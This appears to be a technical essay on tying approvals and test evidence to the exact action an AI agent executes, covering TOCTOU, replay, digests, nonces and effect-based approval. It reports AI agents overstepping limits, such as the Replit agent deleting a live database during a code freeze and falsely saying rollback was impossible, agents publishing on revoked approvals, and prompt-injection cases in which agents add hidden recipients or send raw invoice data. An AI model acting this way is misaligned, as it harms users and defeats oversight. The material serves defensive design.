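# Binding Verification Evidence to the Action It Authorizes

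## How a check can be genuine and still not cover the action

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. It runs commands, edits files and calls other services through software called the harness, which also requests permission from people and tracks the work. Evidence is any record that somebody offers to justify an action, such as a test result, a person's approval, a safety evaluation or an attestation (a signed statement by a named party about a named thing). Somebody usually offers evidence before an agent takes a step that is hard to undo, such as deploying code, sending money or deleting data. Binding ties the evidence to one action through a link that software can check and that fails if either the evidence or the action changes. The verifier is the component that checks the link and decides whether the evidence is good enough.

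Sometimes there is no evidence to check. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit erased records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies from a live database of the company SaaStr, although its user had repeatedly ordered a code freeze. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on permissions for agents, points out that the freeze existed only as words and that no human saw the exact database change before it ran. An approval step might have prevented that. In harder cases, somebody ran the tests or gave approval and the record is authentic, but the agent still does something the record does not cover.

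### One release and three variations

Suppose a coding agent has just fixed a bug and saved its work as commit A, a snapshot of every file in the project's repository. At 10:00 the agent runs the project's tests on A, and they pass. At 10:05 the release owner, who is responsible for what customers run, approves putting A into production. At 10:20 the agent publishes A. If nothing relevant has happened in those twenty minutes, the test result and the approval both cover the release.

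Suppose instead that the agent publishes commit B. It may have tidied one more function at 10:12, or the release script may fetch whatever is newest on the main branch, where a colleague has just added something. Both records are authentic, but their subject, the exact thing they are evidence about, is A and not B. Branch names make this mistake easy because the same name can point to different commits over time. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, describes release workflows that fetch code by branch name after the reviewer has acted, and so run whatever the name points to at that moment.

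Suppose instead that the commit is still A, but something else changes at 10:15. The release owner might hear of a problem and withdraw the approval, or an engineer might upgrade the production database, so that A is about to run against a version nobody tested it with. The database version is a premise of the test result, meaning an outside fact on which the evidence depends. The agent read the approval at 10:06 and does not check again, so it publishes at 10:20 on stale evidence.

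A check can stop being valid before a program acts on it, a problem long known in computer security as time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that check the state of a resource before using it, when that state can change in between. In one example, a program with high privileges checks whether a user may write to a named file, then opens the file by that name. Between the two steps, the user makes the name point to a different file, and the program writes there. *Approved Too Late* (2026), a paper on self-adjusting software in which a language model approves changes, distinguishes whether an action is acceptable when checked from whether the approval still holds when the system applies it.

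Both kinds of fault have reached users. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected seventeen security advisories about approval faults, all since fixed, in three agent products. In twelve, the approval did not cover what the product executed, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it. With the coding agent Claude Code, for example, approval of a plugin at one fixed commit could lead to the newest commit of a branch with the same name. With the agent OpenClaw, approval of a script remained valid after the script's contents were rewritten. Thirteen of the seventeen advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show that these faults occur in shipped software but not how common they are in agents generally.

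In the remaining variation, the agent publishes A at 10:20, the connection drops before a confirmation arrives, and the agent runs the release again at 10:22. If publishing only copies files, the second run changes little. If it also emails every customer, each customer gets two emails, although the release owner agreed to only one. Replay is presenting genuine evidence again for an occasion the issuer did not issue it for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *replay attack* describes capturing genuine access messages and sending them again to gain unauthorized access. The agent's retry also reuses genuine evidence, but involves no hostile party.

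### The parts of a piece of evidence

Each of these mishaps breaks one part of the evidence and leaves the rest intact. Six parts are enough to describe a test result, approval, attestation or evaluation: the issuer, the subject, the claim, the conditions under which the issuer obtained it, the time, and the permitted use.

| Part | Test result, 10:00 | Approval, 10:05 | What breaks it in the example |
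|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | the test service | the release owner | nothing |
| Subject | commit A | commit A, going to production | the agent publishes B |
| Claim | the tests passed | this release may go ahead | nothing |
| Conditions | the software and database versions in the test | production as it stood at 10:05 | an engineer upgrades the database at 10:15 |
| Time | true at 10:00 | in force from 10:05 until the owner withdraws it | the owner withdraws it at 10:15 |
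| Permitted use | any decision about A under the same conditions | one release | the agent runs the release twice |

The withdrawal and the database upgrade both make evidence stale, but different people know about them. The release owner knows whether the approval stands but may not know that the database has changed, while the engineer may know about the upgrade but not the withdrawal. A verifier that consults only one of them may therefore miss a change that matters. The test result and the approval also differ in permitted use. A test result on A can support many decisions about A as long as the conditions hold, but an approval for one release can't be reused after that release.

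The issuer and the claim stay the same in all three variations, but they also matter. A passing test is a claim about how code behaved, while an approval gives permission, so neither can replace the other. An agent is also a poor issuer of evidence about itself, and UT Austin's slides accordingly do not count an agent's own report as evidence. The Replit agent, for example, told its user that a rollback was impossible, but a restore then worked.

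The same slides show an approval with the parts filled in, for a course tool that publishes a make-up quiz. The tool first prepares a description of the exact action: the course and quiz numbers, the students concerned, the opening and closing times, a fingerprint of the questions, and the preconditions that the quiz is still unpublished and nobody has attempted it. The approval then holds a fingerprint of that whole description, the approver's identity, the time of issue, an expiry fifteen minutes later, and a single-use number. A record that reads "approve deployment" contains only a claim and perhaps an issuer, so whoever acts on it has to guess the rest.

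### Digests, signatures, nonces and sinks

The fingerprint in that record is a digest, a short string that a program computes from content. NIST describes such a value as depending on a file's entire contents and, in another definition, adds that changing a single bit produces a completely different digest. The same content always gives the same digest. A verifier that stored the digest of A at 10:05 can therefore catch commit B by recomputing the digest at 10:20 and comparing the two.

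A digest covers only the content it was computed from. Hossen studied 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories where a person might approve one file, such as a deployment workflow, while the run also reads others. Of the 542 commits that changed any file the run reads, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched, so a digest of that file would have matched before and after each commit. These were all ordinary development commits. The percentage is rough because Hossen chose repositories whose workflows depend on other files, and resampling the repositories gives a range from about 36% to 71%.

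The signer computes a digital signature from a message with a private key that nobody else should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature lets a reader verify where the data came from and that nobody has altered it, and it keeps the signer from denying the signature later. A valid signature does not show whether the message applies to this reader or this release.

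*Defective Sign & Encrypt in S/MIME, PKCS#7, MOSS, PEM, PGP, and XML* (Davis, 2001) gives an email example of this gap. Alice cancels a deal with Bob by signing the message "The deal is off" and encrypting it so that only Bob can read it. Bob decrypts it, keeps her signature in place, encrypts the result for Charlie, Alice's next business partner, and sends it on. Charlie finds a valid signature and concludes that Alice has pulled out of her deal with him. Nobody forged or altered the message, but the text Alice signed didn't include Bob's name. Davis shows that an earlier repair of a similar protocol worked because it made the sender sign the recipient's name along with the message.

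A release owner who signs only the word "approved" leaves the same gap, because the signature will be equally valid when presented with commit A, commit B or next month's release. In *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (1994), Abadi and Needham advise that a message's meaning should depend only on its content, because one message may pass for another if part of its meaning is left to context. They also advise stating the conditions for acting on a message, so that a reviewer can judge them. For the release, this means signing a statement that includes the digest of A, the production target, the time limit and the number of releases allowed. Formats for signed statements about software, such as in-toto and SLSA, put the subject's digest inside the signed part for this reason.

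Even a time inside the signed part can be wrong, because the signer wrote it. Barker (2009) warns in guidance for NIST that a stated signing time gives no assurance unless the reader can trust its accuracy. The time on an approval marked 10:05, for example, is reliable only if the clock that supplied it was accurate.

A nonce is a value meant to be used only once, and NIST's *nonce* entry gives its usual purpose as telling live data from replayed data. A verifier can send a fresh random number and accept only an answer that contains it, which rules out answers prepared earlier. Alternatively, the issuer can put a number into an approval and the verifier can strike it off a list at first use. The quiz approval works this way, and the list stops the second release at 10:22. Without the list, the number would not prevent reuse. Even with it, a repeated action can get through if the agent sends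 the request under a fresh number.

Where these checks happen matters. An effect is what an action changes in the world, as distinct from the command that requests it. A sink is the component that makes the effect lasting, such as a database, a payment system or, in the example, the release service that switches customers to commit A. The sink is the last component that can stop the release. If it compares only digests, a withdrawal at 10:15 will not stop the release, because A has not changed. Santos-Grueiro's proposal, commit-time authorization, puts the decisive check at the sink.

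Santos-Grueiro also ran an experiment similar to the release example. Agents fixed old bugs in the software library Requests, tested their work, made a commit and published it through a release service. After an agent had read the approval for production, the release owner silently revoked it. When the service checked the state of the repository but ignored the approval, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to production in all twelve runs, and every commit they published passed its tests. This was expected, since the service had no way to block a release over a revoked approval. The twelve matching runs in which the service did check the approval are more informative. The release instructions named a command for looking up the approval's status, but none of the agents in these runs used it before first trying to publish. The experiment had only two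 bug-fixing tasks, so the exact counts are weak evidence.

### Why agents make the problem common

When a person approves a release and presses the button a few seconds later, little can change between the check and the action. Agents lengthen that interval because they reason between steps and wait for people. In LangChain's agent software, a task that stops to ask for input waits indefinitely, so an approval requested on Friday may arrive on Monday, after colleagues have changed the system it concerns. The interrupted step then restarts from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs a second time, and any message it sent is sent again.

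Retries and crashes also cause actions to repeat. An agent that receives a timeout cannot tell whether the action failed or only the reply was lost. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents which simply retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded, especially at higher fault rates. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve agent frameworks and found reports of problems with tool-call side effects in every one, including emails sent again, repeated charges and a tool that ran again after the user had approved it. None of the frameworks enforced a rule that a call takes effect exactly once. The reports are mostly issues filed by users and maintainers, so they show how widespread the problem is across frameworks but not how often it occurs.

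Evidence can also lose detail when one agent delegates a job to another. A summary such as "tests pass, release approved" can be passed on without the commit, the time or the conditions. Notes kept between sessions can lose the same details. Each new session of a long-running agent "begins with no memory of what came before", according to the AI company Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, so agents leave notes for later sessions. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets its Claude models keep files for this purpose. A note from Monday that the owner has approved A will still be in the file on Thursday, even if the owner has since withdrawn the approval.

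An agent may not act on updated information even when its notes contain it. In the harder tests of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents retrieved notes containing the latest correct value in 55 episodes and acted on it in 30 of them. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly invalidates an old memory, found that a model can recognize a memory as outdated and still not apply the new fact. Models were also highly susceptible to questions that assumed the outdated fact, and "the release is approved, so please publish it" is a request of that form. Both works test memory in general, not approvals, so applying their results to releases is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

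An agent can make its own evidence stale. In a test with LangChain, Santos-Grueiro had five models update a support ticket, and each model bundled two changes that a person had approved while the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to a new version, which ended the approval for the second. LangChain's standard path applied the second change anyway, all five times. The test's policy tied approval to the version of the whole ticket. A looser policy might have allowed both changes, so whether this was a fault depends on what the approver meant to approve.

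## What an approval names: command text, arguments or effect

Whether LangChain's second ticket change was a fault depends on what the approver meant. An approval record can settle that beforehand if it names something definite. Its designer has roughly four choices, from coarse to fine: the tool, the text of the command, the full arguments, or the effect that those arguments will have. For the release of commit A, they look like this:

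| The approval names | For the release | What can still differ at 10:20 |
|---|---|---|
| the tool | the agent may use the release tool | the commit, the target and everything else |
| the command text | `release main --notify customers` | which commit `main` points to, and what the release script does |
| the full arguments | commit A, to production, notify the customer list | who is on the customer list |
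| the resolved effect | production switches to A, and 412 named customers get one email | only what the description leaves out |

Coarse approvals take little effort, because one question covers many actions and the harness doesn't need to analyze any of them. UT Austin's slides suggest matching the approval to the damage an action could do. Under this scheme, an agent may read files or run tests without asking. A person approves the exact action before an email, a grade or a deployment goes out. Deleting data requires approval from two people or an emergency procedure.

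The same command text can have different effects in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and compile again. The agent proposes the usual command, `make clean && make`. The Makefile, a file of build instructions inside the project, determines what this command deletes. In one of the paper's two sample projects, the command removes only files that the next build recreates, while in the other it removes the source code and the repository's history. An approver who reads only the command cannot tell which of these it will delete.

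*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports, 31 of which involved approval prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, yet approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had switched the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of them in a session.

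### Building a record of one exact action

The quiz approval in UT Austin's slides holds a digest of a full description of the action. The software that requests approval at 10:05 and the sink that acts at 10:20 must compute the same digest whenever they describe the same action. This is difficult because any change to the description's text changes its digest. For example, `{"commit":"A","target":"production"}` and `{"target":"production","commit":"A"}` request the same release but have different digests.

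A canonical form allows only one way to write each request. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON, a text format in which agents commonly write tool requests. A program sorts fields by name, including those in nested objects, and removes the spaces between elements. It writes numbers and text in one fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5, and encodes the result as UTF-8. Lists keep their original order.

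Both sides have to follow such rules exactly. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit writes decimal numbers the way Python does. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found that three of five sample numbers would therefore get a different digest in a verifier written in another programming language. The mismatch blocks a valid approval, which is inconvenient but harmless.

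RFC 8785 settles only spelling. It has no rule for deciding that `./notes.txt` and `/home/ana/notes.txt` are the same file. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, a service that stands between an agent and its tools, which also puts the content of a request into a standard form. It writes out file paths in full, for instance, and puts email addresses in lower case. An approval then goes through four steps:

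1. The agent sends a tool call, and the gateway turns it into a description, Δ. This lists the tool, the kind of effect (such as send, pay or delete), every argument with its type, every target, the user, the agent, the session, and the times of issue and expiry.
2. The gateway computes the digest h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)), where JCS is the canonical form from RFC 8785 and SHA-256 is a standard digest function.
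3. The approver reads a summary on a phone. The phone signs a value computed from h, the approval's identifier and a nonce. The agent has no access to the phone's private key, so it cannot approve its own request.
4. When the agent asks to proceed, the gateway runs the description it stored in step 1. If the agent sends its arguments again and their digest differs from h, the gateway runs nothing.

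Because the gateway runs the stored description, the agent cannot restate the request after the approval.

*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, also ties an approval to one exact call. If a reviewer approves sending one text to one recipient, for example, the permit lists the operation and each argument with its role. The paper includes a theorem that every protected call used up a matching permit from earlier in the same task. One version of the software compares the call and the permit piece by piece. Another compares their digests, which assumes that two different calls never have the same digest.

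A canonical form can also merge requests that differ in wording. *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer for agents, takes an English sentence and two tool requests, one to "deploy" and one to "release" the same payments service. It reduces all three to a single action with a single digest. The approver then doesn't have to answer the same question three times, but whoever writes the merging rules has to be right about what the tools do. If the release tool also emails customers and the deploy tool does not, an approval of the deploy request would also cover the email.

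### Why a verifier must refuse ambiguous requests

A digest identifies the exact text of a request, but people and programs may still interpret that text differently. Suppose a payment request contains two fields named `amount`, one set to 100 and the other to 10,000. Some programs keep the first value and others keep the last, so the approval screen might show 100 while the payment service pays 10,000, even though the digest of the original text matches throughout. RFC 8785 therefore forbids repeated field names and requires programs that handle signed data to stop if a check fails.

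Kodathala and colleagues extend this strictness to content. Each tool declares which arguments it accepts, and the gateway denies any call that contains others. A simpler design would allow the call and include the unknown argument in the digest, but that would bind the approval to an argument nobody understood. The gateway also allows only one amount and one currency per call.

A branch name such as "main" is ambiguous too, because it can later point to a different commit. The software can either look up the commit before requesting approval and put that commit in the record, or refuse the request. If it picks a commit after approval, it makes a decision that belonged to the release owner.

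In UT Austin's design, a blocked action returns the reason, the state the check found, and a newly prepared action for a person to approve, which gives the agent a way to continue. The slides also warn against treating an approver's absence as consent.

For shell commands, however, strict refusal causes frequent interruptions. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) presents a prototype that labels a command "uninspectable" and asks a person whenever it cannot determine what the command does. It applied this label to 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal command use. It also let through 10.0% of 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, all through programs on its trusted list. A longer trusted list would reduce interruptions but let more misuse through without human review.

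People would probably stop reading prompts that appear for most ordinary commands. Strict refusal works better for payments and releases, because the designers of those systems can list every argument in advance.

### What shipped products left out of the record

The seventeen fixed advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected show which details get lost in practice. Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. The vendor's advisory or the public vulnerability record had to name a fixed version, an approval or policy, and a lasting effect outside the scope of that approval or policy. The rules excluded forged approvals and command-parsing mistakes. Santos-Grueiro also left out four other advisories that could be read in more than one way.

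In twelve of the seventeen, the approval never covered what ran:

- Six concern the command itself. The product ran a different program or different arguments from those that the person saw or the product recorded. In two of the six, the display had simply left some arguments out.
- Three concern the place. OpenClaw ran an approved action in another directory or on another connected machine.
- In the other three, OpenClaw ran a request with different environment settings, Claude Code installed the newest commit of a branch instead of the approved one, and Claude Code extended trust in one folder to scripts from another.

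The remaining five approvals stayed in effect after something changed. Besides the rewritten OpenClaw script, the changes included an edit to an approved server's configuration, a command name that now referred to a different program, and a link that now pointed to a different directory. In the fifth case, an operator tightened the policy while an approved action was queued, and the action still ran.

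Vendors classified four of these five, but none of the other twelve, under CWE-367, MITRE's entry for flaws in which something can change between being checked and being used. In the twelve, nothing had changed since the approval, so checking for changes would not have helped and they needed a different kind of fix. Seven of the seventeen fixes add details to what the product records or what the approver sees, such as the arguments, the directory or the machine. Only three check an outside fact, such as the digest of the script.

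Agent frameworks also differ in what an approval names. Kodathala and colleagues tested whether an action could be altered between its approval and its execution, and could measure this for eight approval mechanisms. Three blocked altered actions, one did so partly, and four let a different action run. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties each approval to one canonical request and rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ. LangGraph, LangChain's library for long-running agents, runs the action with whatever arguments are in its saved state when the run resumes. These are the defaults, and teams can add their own checks.

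### Approving the resolved effect

Even when the arguments match exactly, an action's effect can differ from what was approved if an argument refers to something that can change. "Email the customer list" has the same arguments at 10:05 and at 10:20, even if a colleague adds 3,000 names in between. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* introduces the term "stale consent" for this problem and proposes EffectGuard, a wrapper around an agent's tools.

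EffectGuard begins with a dry run, which works out what a risky call would do without doing it. For the email, this means replacing the list with the people on it. The user approves that resolved effect. Immediately before execution, EffectGuard checks again and lets the call proceed only if

effect at execution ⊆ effect approved,

meaning that the call will do nothing beyond what the user approved. If two customers have left the list since 10:05, the email can still go out, because the user approved everyone who remains. If one customer has joined, EffectGuard stops it.

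The test used 1,377 valid proposals that language models generated in four controlled settings. When approval named the tool, the session or the arguments, about 107 of the proposals (7.8%) led to an unsafe effect broader than the approved one. With EffectGuard, none did, which is unsurprising because it blocks exactly the kind of broadening the test counted. The 7.8% comes from settings built to study the problem, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in everyday use. The comparison with two other safeguards is more useful.

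Snapshot locking ties an approval to the state of the system when it was given and refuses the action if that state has changed. It also prevented every unsafe effect, but it blocked harmless actions whose effect had not grown. For example, it would stop the email if a customer had left the mailing list. EffectGuard blocked no harmless actions.

Resolved-argument approval replaces each name with what it stands for before anyone approves. The email tool then receives 412 addresses instead of "the customer list". This worked well where it was possible, but it applied to only 49.0% of cases. It also let unsafe effects through when an argument pointed to something that could change, or when the tool filled in a default. For instance, an approval to share document 17 identifies the document exactly but still covers text that somebody adds later. A calendar tool with a default of inviting the whole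 team can invite them even though no argument mentions the team.

Tools that accept a name whose referent can change, such as "the current list", produced substantially more openings for stale consent than tools that take concrete values. A developer can therefore remove part of the problem before any approval takes place by requiring concrete values.

Wu and colleagues go further than the dry run with Caper, a system that runs each shell command before anyone approves it. Caper saves a snapshot of a sealed environment, runs the command there, and records changes to files, attempts to use the network and reads of passwords or keys. The approver, another language model, compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed environment. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. An approved command runs only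 once, so no later run can turn out differently from the one the approver judged.

Agents under Caper caused harm in 6.7% of 682 coding tasks, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% under six existing systems. On 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command called a tool containing the harmful code, the rate was 7.8% under Caper and at least 35.3% under the other systems. Caper wrongly blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Wu and colleagues ran each system once per task, so small differences mean little, but the differences in harm rates between Caper and the other systems are large.

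Caper can undo only what happens inside the sealed environment, so it blocks outside network access. Restoring a snapshot can't reverse an email or a bank transfer. For actions like these, the software has to predict the effect, and the approval is only as reliable as that prediction.

### Effects that the approved text never mentions

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) measured this gap in Claude Code. The agents worked on ordinary tasks in projects that Wang had prepared, with no attacker involved.

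Wang's definition compares a grant, G, with a call, c, that the harness later runs. D_G(c) is true if the grant admits the call, which requires the right tool, text, agent and session. E(c, σ) stands for everything the call does when the machine is in state σ, and Perm_G(c) for the effects that the wording of the grant licenses. Binding fails if the harness runs c without asking again and at least one of these holds:

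- ¬D_G(c): the grant does not admit the call.
- E(c, σ) ⊈ Perm_G(c): the call does something that the grant does not license.

One test used a commit hook, a script that runs automatically at each commit. The user had approved exactly `git commit -m "wip"`, but the hook added every changed file to the commit, including a file of scratch notes the user had not meant to commit. The notes ended up in the commit in 9 of 20 runs (45%, 95% interval 26% to 66%).

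In ten of the other runs, the agent tried a narrower command, such as one that committed only the source file. Claude Code refused it because its text differed from the approved text. The same check allowed the command that did too much because its text matched.

Wang then designed a token to bind approvals more tightly. The token is a keyed digest of seven values: the approver, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope and the expiry. Only a holder of the secret key can compute it. Before each call, a program recomputes the digest from the call's details and refuses the call if no stored token matches. Wang replayed the recorded runs through this check.

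| What happened in the test | Runs without the token | Runs with the token |
|---|---|---|
| A helper agent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| A new session used an approval from an earlier one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| An approved commit set off a hook that added a file | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| An approved test command read a file that the grant did not mention | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
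| An approved command name started a different program | 20 of 20 | not tested |
| The agent's description left out the file that its command touched | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| The agent used a shell command in place of an approved web tool | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

The token stopped the helper agents and the new sessions because their identifiers differ from those in the grant, which changes the digest. Six further live runs gave the same result. In the commit test, nearly every value matched the grant. The token stopped only one commit, which had an extra `&& git status` at the end that Claude Code allowed.

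The user had approved the test command as a pattern, `npm run test *`, before any particular command existed. The token could therefore bind only the pattern, and every command that fits it passes.

Longer tokens would not help with the hook, because the extra effect arises in another program after the check ends. Checking for changes since the approval would not help either, because the hook was already in place by then. Catching the effect would require examining what the command does before approving it, as EffectGuard's dry run and Caper's trial run attempt to do. Wang did not test such a check.

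The rates should be read with some caution. Wang decided that an approval does not extend to helper agents or later sessions, but some users would allow both. The test of a new session used a made-up identifier for the earlier session. Notes from previous sessions also leaked into the runs, so the runs were not fully independent. These limitations don't affect the reason the token fails on hooks, which follows from what the token checks.

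### What the approver sees

People can't tell from a digest what action it represents, so the approver decides from a description. European payment rules combine the description and the binding in one requirement, called dynamic linking. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the code that authenticates a remote payment must be specific to one amount and one payee, the payer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code. If someone approves €200 for a landlord, nobody can use the code to send €2,000 or pay anyone else. An ordinary one-time code lacks this protection because it is not tied to a particular payment.

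An approval can be correctly bound to an action that the approver was never shown, as happened in the February 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Several people at Bybit had to sign each transfer from one of its reserve wallets. Attackers tampered with the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions so that it showed a routine transfer. The signatures were genuine and covered exactly the transaction that ran, but that transaction gave the attackers control of the wallet. They took about $1.5 billion, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

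Approval on a phone does not remove this risk. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the phone signs a value without showing what it stands for, so the approver depends on the page the gateway serves. An agent cannot alter that page, but someone who took over the gateway could.

With agents, the weak point is often the description of the action, because the agent itself writes it. Weng borrows a principle from digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign", and sets four conditions for approvals. A trusted component must generate the description from the action itself. The description must include the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go. The agent must not be able to alter the display or answer for the user. The approval must cover only the action displayed.

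Software can easily reduce a payment to an amount and a payee, but an agent's shell command may need substantial analysis before anyone can say what it does.

Kodathala and colleagues tested how much the source of a request's description matters. In one attack, a user asked an agent to email a report to a manager, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outside address. All fifteen language models acting as approvers approved the request when they read the agent's own account, which left out the copy. All fifteen refused when they read a card that the gateway had built from the actual call, with both recipients in the title. Across all the attacks, the card raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material.

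These were models, and people may do worse. Wu and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have been fine, but the approval rate could also be that high because users have stopped reading the prompts.

### Harmless steps that complete a forbidden sequence

An approver can see an accurate description of the exact action and still not know the fact that makes it wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted, and the file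 name looks normal, so an approver would have to know where the file's contents came from to see the problem.

Automated approvers have the same difficulty. *Same Action, Different Justification* built pairs of cases that end in the same action, but the steps leading to it were authorized in only one case. Three language models judged the cases from only the tool, target and parameters. They scored near zero when the answer depended on how far one agent's authority passed to another, or on whether the chain of authorization would pass a check. In the cases that depended on the chain, they mostly erred by allowing the action.

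Hossain and colleagues tried to repair this with a better display. Their software records each step and traces which files the agent made from which others. The display then puts the user's original restriction next to a sentence about the combined effect, for instance that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restriction. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

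| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next step | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same with exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came with the added information. The log and the final display contain the same facts, so the difference between them measures only the effect of arrangement. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in favor of the final display, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The arrangement probably helps, but the results are also consistent with no effect. The study had only 20 people per display, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their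 analysis.

Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the final display and 7 of 30 with the log.

The display also depends on software that finds the connection. In a separate test without volunteers, the software caught 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions directly, the share of cases in which one agent carried out an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. If part of a file's history is missing, the software reports the result as unknown, and in this test it blocked those actions as well. If the software misses a violation, the approver's screen doesn't show it, and the request looks like any other email to the auditor.

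## How a verifier tells that evidence is recent

Suppose the release owner read a clear and complete description at 10:05 and approved it. At 10:20 the release service still has to determine whether the approval and the test result are current. Digests and signatures can't show this, because both would still verify a year later. Designers of network protocols faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they wanted two computers to agree on a secret key.

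### An old key that passed for new

*Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) describes how Alice and Bob can start a private conversation with the help of a trusted server. Each shares a long-term key with the server, which generates a new session key, K, for each conversation. Below, `{...}_Bob` is text encrypted with the key that Bob shares with the server, `{...}_K` is text encrypted with the session key, and `nA` and `nB` are nonces.

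1. Alice to server: `Alice, Bob, nA`
2. Server to Alice: `{nA, Bob, K, {K, Alice}_Bob}_Alice`
3. Alice to Bob: `{K, Alice}_Bob`
4. Bob to Alice: `{nB}_K`
5. Alice to Bob: `{nB - 1}_K`

Alice finds her own nonce in message 2, so she knows that the server has only just written it. Message 3 is genuine evidence from the server that K is for talking to Alice, but Bob can't tell whether it is recent because it contains no date and nothing that he chose. Needham and Schroeder saw that Bob could recognize a replay only by remembering every key Alice had ever used, so they added messages 4 and 5 to protect him.

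*Timestamps in key distribution protocols* (Denning and Sacco, 1981) considers what happens if a session key K leaks. An attacker records message 3 and later obtains K, perhaps by theft. The attacker replays the message to Bob, who answers with a fresh nonce encrypted with K. The attacker decrypts the nonce, subtracts one and sends it back. The reply proves that somebody who knows K is present now, but not that K is new. *Authentication Revisited* later noted that an enemy could go on posing as Alice indefinitely.

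Denning and Sacco's repair puts the server's time, T, inside both encrypted parts:

1. Alice to server: `Alice, Bob`
2. Server to Alice: `{Bob, K, T, {K, Alice, T}_Bob}_Alice`
3. Alice to Bob: `{K, Alice, T}_Bob`

Bob compares the timestamp T with his own clock and refuses the key K if T is too old. The attacker cannot change T without Bob's long-term key. The timestamp also replaces the two-message handshake at the end. Needham and Schroeder's repair kept the nonces but had Bob send his at the start, so that the server could encrypt it next to K in message 3.

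The timestamp does not stop a quick replay, so recent evidence may already have been used. The Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key* entry describes an attack in which somebody resends message 3 while the timestamp T is still recent, leading Bob to believe that Alice wants a second conversation.

The repair also made Bob's safety depend on his clock, and Denning and Sacco did not discuss how to protect clocks. *Kerberos With Clocks Adrift* (Davis, Geer and Ts'o, 1996) describes the consequences for Kerberos, a widely used login system built on the repaired protocol. Kerberos tolerated clocks that were up to five minutes apart, so a recorded message stayed usable for five minutes, and each server was supposed to keep a list of recent timestamps to catch repeats. A computer may restart after a power failure without the correct time, and an attacker who replays the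 previous day's traffic to it can then get it to accept a stolen key from that day. Davis and colleagues proposed one exchange with a nonce when a machine joins the network. This lets the machine measure the difference between its clock and the server's, so it can rely on timestamps from then on.

### Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers

In remote attestation, a device signs evidence about the software it is running, and a distant verifier decides whether to trust the device. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, an architecture from the body that writes many of the internet's standards, sets out three ways to show that such evidence is recent. For the test result on commit A, they would work like this:

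| Method | What the parties exchange | What the verifier relies on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The test service signs the time together with the result | Both clocks, and a known limit on the difference between them | A wrong clock makes an old result look new |
| Nonce | The verifier sends an unpredictable number, and the test service signs it together with the result | Good randomness, its own clock, and a stored record of each number it is waiting for | The test service signs an old result with a new number |
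| Epoch identifier | A distributor regularly sends everyone a new identifier, and the test service signs the latest one together with the result | The distributor and prompt delivery | Somebody delays the identifiers, so old results still pass |

To check a signed timestamp, the verifier subtracts it from the current time and compares the difference with a threshold, which must be large enough to allow for clock error. Timestamps need no extra messages, and an issuer can sign one without knowing who will read it. Software update systems use the same idea when they give metadata an expiry date. However, some devices have no trustworthy clock. In many processors with a protected area for sensitive work, the only clock is outside that area, where other software may be able to change it.

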